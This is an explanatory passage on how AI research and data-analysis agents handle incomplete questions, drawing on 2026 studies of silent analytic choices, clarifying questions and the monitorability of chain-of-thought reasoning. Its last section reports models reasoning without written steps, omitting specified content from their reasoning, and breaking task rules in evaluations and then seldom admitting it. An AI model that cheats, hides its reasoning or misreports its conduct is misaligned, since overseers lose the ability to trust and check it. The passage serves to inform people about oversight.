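The shuffled data can be used for a test that requires less agreement. A user can give an agent real and shuffled versions of the data without saying which is which. If the agent finds the effect that its persona favours in both, its finding deserves little trust, however people would weight the alternatives. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose two related checks that alter an agent's inputs to see whether it can tell a real pattern from noise. They tried them with Codex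 on 11 real datasets. In six, the evidence did not properly support a "yes", although a single run could have produced one, and the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answer was. Such checks can expose an agent that finds patterns in noise, but they would not show a minister whether "immigration" in the report meant people who had lived in the country for decades or people who had just arrived.

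## Research agents and incomplete questions: which choices get reported

If a report does not tell the minister which measure of immigration it used, that choice is silent. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems fail to report such choices. Some give the systems incomplete questions and check whether the answers mention what is missing, and others compare the program behind an analysis with the written report.

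### Removing part of the question

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that plans its own web searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do with incomplete questions.

The study began with what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent in their own work for two weeks and reworded each question until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked. Of these originals, 45 per cent lacked part of the scope, such as the period or the group of people, 37 per cent lacked a technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference, such as what the answer should compare.

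Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from nearly 900 test questions, and checked the results themselves. Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which are fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Another AI system scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on the largest set of questions.

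| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Technical terms made generic | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Removing preferences usually did less damage. On the other two sets of questions, removing everything lowered the scores by 26 to 53 per cent.

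Removing information from the questions did not make the citations worse. With complete questions, about 50 per cent of the documents DR Tulu cited supported its claims, which is a poor record, and the figure was nearly the same with everything removed. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 71 to 69 per cent, which could be chance. Tongyi DeepResearch does not give explicit citations.

One question was about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor could have checked every reference, found them all accurate, and still had an answer mainly about the wrong patients.

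The scores are harsh because they compare an answer with a question the agent never saw. An answer about the lungs may be a good response to a general question about bleeding. It matters more whether the agent told the reader how it interpreted the question.

### Noticing the gap

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to the shortened questions by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three sets of questions when everything had been removed.

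| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption. GPT-5.4 was an exception on the largest set, where it asked about the gap in 18 per cent of cases and stated an assumption in 8 per cent. When only the scope was missing, which was the most common omission in the junior researchers' questions, no agent asked in more than 2 per cent of cases on any set.

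These rates probably overstate the agents' failure, because some shortened questions have no visible gap. One original question asked how a drug works against moderate-to-severe eczema. Without "moderate-to-severe", the question is still complete, and an agent that answers it has overlooked nothing. But a user who cared about severity would not learn that the answer might cover milder cases.

In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more of their score than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps. Suppose small gaps lower an answer's score by 0.1 points and large gaps lower it by 0.4, and an agent states assumptions only for the large ones. Its answers with stated assumptions will then score much worse than the others, even if stating the assumption had no effect.

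The scores also leave out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the reader can reject it. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", DR Tulu stated that it had interpreted the question as about two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But a biologist reading that explanation would know what had gone wrong and could ask again with the name included, whereas the doctor in the tonsil example would have to work out the problem from the contents of the answer.

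### Choices in the code that the report leaves out

When an AI system analyses data, its program is a fuller record of the steps behind the result than its report is. *ForkSCOPE* compares program and report for 204 AI analyses from the soccer experiment, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for 19 human teams from the original study that had shared their code. A language model identifies the analytic decisions in each program, such as dropping players with no skin-tone rating, and searches the report for statements that refer to them. A decision that the report doesn't mention counts as silent.

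About 7 to 9 per cent of decisions were silent, meaning the report did not mention them at all. The average analysis contained about 18 decisions, so a typical report left out one or two.

A separate measure, *recall*, is the share of the decisions in the code that can be recovered from the report alone. It was about 0.64 for the AI reports and 0.53 for the human ones. Recall sets a higher standard, because a report can mention a decision without describing it well enough to reconstruct it. An analyst might write "we adjusted for player characteristics" when the program adjusts for height and position but not age. The decision isn't silent, because anyone with the program can match that sentence to the adjustment, but a reader with only the report can't tell which characteristics the analyst used.

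For an analysis with 18 decisions, a recall of 0.64 means a reader could recover 11 or 12 of them. Officials normally receive the report without the code, so recall is the better guide to what they can see. By that measure, more than a third of the decisions could not be recovered from the AI reports.

The human reports did no better. When they mentioned a decision, their description matched the code 85 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the AI reports. There is no evidence here that an official would have learned more by hiring people, although the comparison includes only 19 human teams and the researchers caution that their method recovered the human decisions less reliably.

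The figure of 7 to 9 per cent is uncertain. In one comparison, using a different language model to match code with text roughly doubled it, and the researchers have not established which model was more accurate. The count also treats all decisions alike, so it doesn't show how many of the unreported ones involved value judgments.

The silent decisions may not include the ones that changed the answer. *ForkSCOPE* estimates separately how strongly each choice was associated with an agent's verdict on the soccer hypothesis. The method of calculating standard errors, a mainly technical matter, had the strongest association. The choice of which characteristics to adjust for can determine what kind of unfairness the analysis detects, but its association with the verdict was weak and could easily be due to chance. Because nobody assigned these choices at random, an association may reflect other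 choices that the same agents tended to make.

Even the code can be incomplete, because an agent may deliver only one of the specifications it tried. *ForkSCOPE* found signs that agents had tried others outside the delivered code, so a log of everything the agent ran is more useful than the final program.

### How much a prepared list would have missed

Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in 207 of their soccer analyses using a prepared list of 21 kinds. Of the 1,120 items they extracted, 33 per cent fitted no kind on the list.

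*ForkSCOPE* builds its list from the analyses themselves, by grouping decisions that answer the same question. It recovered at least 91 per cent of the 11 decision points in Bertran and colleagues' codebook. However, 60 per cent of the decision points that analyses reached most often were missing from that codebook, and more than half of the analyses reached several of these. Some omissions are harmless, such as an instruction to hide warning messages, but Bertran and colleagues gave an example in which a decision outside their list changed the conclusion.

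A complete specification is hard to write in advance, but running the agents first can help identify the choices that need settling. *ForkSCOPE* found 317 decision points, but only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also had the analyses split substantially between different options. A soccer league could read through those 17 questions, settle the ones that involve values and leave the technical ones to statisticians.

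The short list is also fairly stable. When the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 decision points that more than ten analyses had reached in one version also appeared in the other, though the rare ones varied much more. Human raters found that some decision points combined two choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them, so people would have to check the list before using it. Mapping 223 analyses of a single dataset cost $804 in computing.

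### When agents ask the user

An agent can also reveal a choice by asking about it before starting work. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much this helps. They removed one or two pieces of information from long office, programming and software tasks, then ran agents on them to see whether the missing information mattered. They discarded tasks that had become different but clear requests. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users. This left 285 incomplete tasks.

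Five models, all now superseded, tried these tasks with and without a simulated user who knew the missing information. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47 per cent when it could not ask the user questions and 78 per cent when it could. With complete instructions, it had succeeded on all of them. Asking therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost when information was missing.

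Asking more questions did not always help more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on these tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of its attempts, often more than once, while Sonnet asked in 73 per cent. On the programming tasks, Sonnet asked in 11 per cent of attempts and gained nothing.

Instructions also affected how often Sonnet asked questions. It asked 266 when told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Officials should know that if they ask an agent not to bother them, they will get fewer interruptions but more wrong guesses.

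Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out completely. Agents given a phrase such as "the file" often guessed confidently but wrongly, while an obviously missing detail might prompt them to ask a question. "Average wait" and "immigration" are vague in the same way. However, the study did not cover requests with several valid interpretations, so it gives only indirect evidence about unforced choices.

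*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap. It took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints (such as which files the agent could open) vague in some versions and absent in others. Five models attempted every version, each in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, totalling 20,160 runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete task. The table shows the versions that lacked the information.

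| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if users had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. An agent without the constraints finishes as often as before but breaks rules it never saw. The agent can't fairly be blamed for that, but the low estimate in the last row shows that it seldom checked. No run in that row succeeded without asking, so the whole gain comes from the runs that asked. If those runs succeeded at the usual rate for complete instructions, 76.5 per cent, then only about 4 per cent of runs asked (3.2/76.5).

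A question that doesn't say whether to average per rider or per route is more like one with a missing constraint than one with a missing goal. The agent can finish the calculation either way, so nothing forces it to stop. People should therefore not count on an agent to ask about the choices they would most want to make themselves. Huang and colleagues similarly advise users to state the constraints and the goal first.

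How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, software that users may never think about. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, while agents in the other three asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent. These rates varied more between harnesses than between models.

### Visible reasoning as a record of choices

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, called their *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can contain choices that the final report omits. In the immigration agents' notes, for example, one agent questioned its method after an unwelcome result. However, the chain of thought may not include every unreported choice.

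The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gives reasons to doubt it. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

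One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this even when told they were being monitored. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the 13 models in that study followed instructions about their reasoning in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. The newer models in AISI's tests were better at leaving out specified content, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested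 this only with explicit instructions, so its results do not show how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

The trend seems likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to better initial training, and control over those steps to later training. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

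Most of this research is about catching AI systems that misbehave, but a system can leave a choice unreported without misbehaving and with hardly any thought. A system that takes "average" to mean per rider may never consider the alternative, in which case even a completely honest chain of thought would not mention it. Written reasoning can show that a system weighed a choice, but reasoning that mentions no choice does not show that there was none.

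Asking the system afterwards is not a reliable substitute. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which five models sometimes broke the rules of a task. Some wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they broke the rules, and when asked, the models admitted it less than half the time. Admitting to cheating is different from listing one's assumptions, but a user who asks "what did you assume?" should not treat the reply as complete.

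A record of what the system did is more dependable. This would be the code and a log of every run for a data analysis, or the searches for a research report. Wen and colleagues traced where the words in their agents' searches came from. When a question lacked information, fewer words came from the user's question and more came from outside the question, the earlier searches and the documents the agent had read. This suggests that the agents were filling the gap from their training. Wen and colleagues propose using the share of words from outside these sources as a warning sign.

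If an agent that received the shortened question about bleeding had searched for "coughing up blood", a second program could have flagged that the user never mentioned coughing. The same check would miss an agent that searched for "average bus wait" and used the average per rider, because every word in that search could have come from the user.
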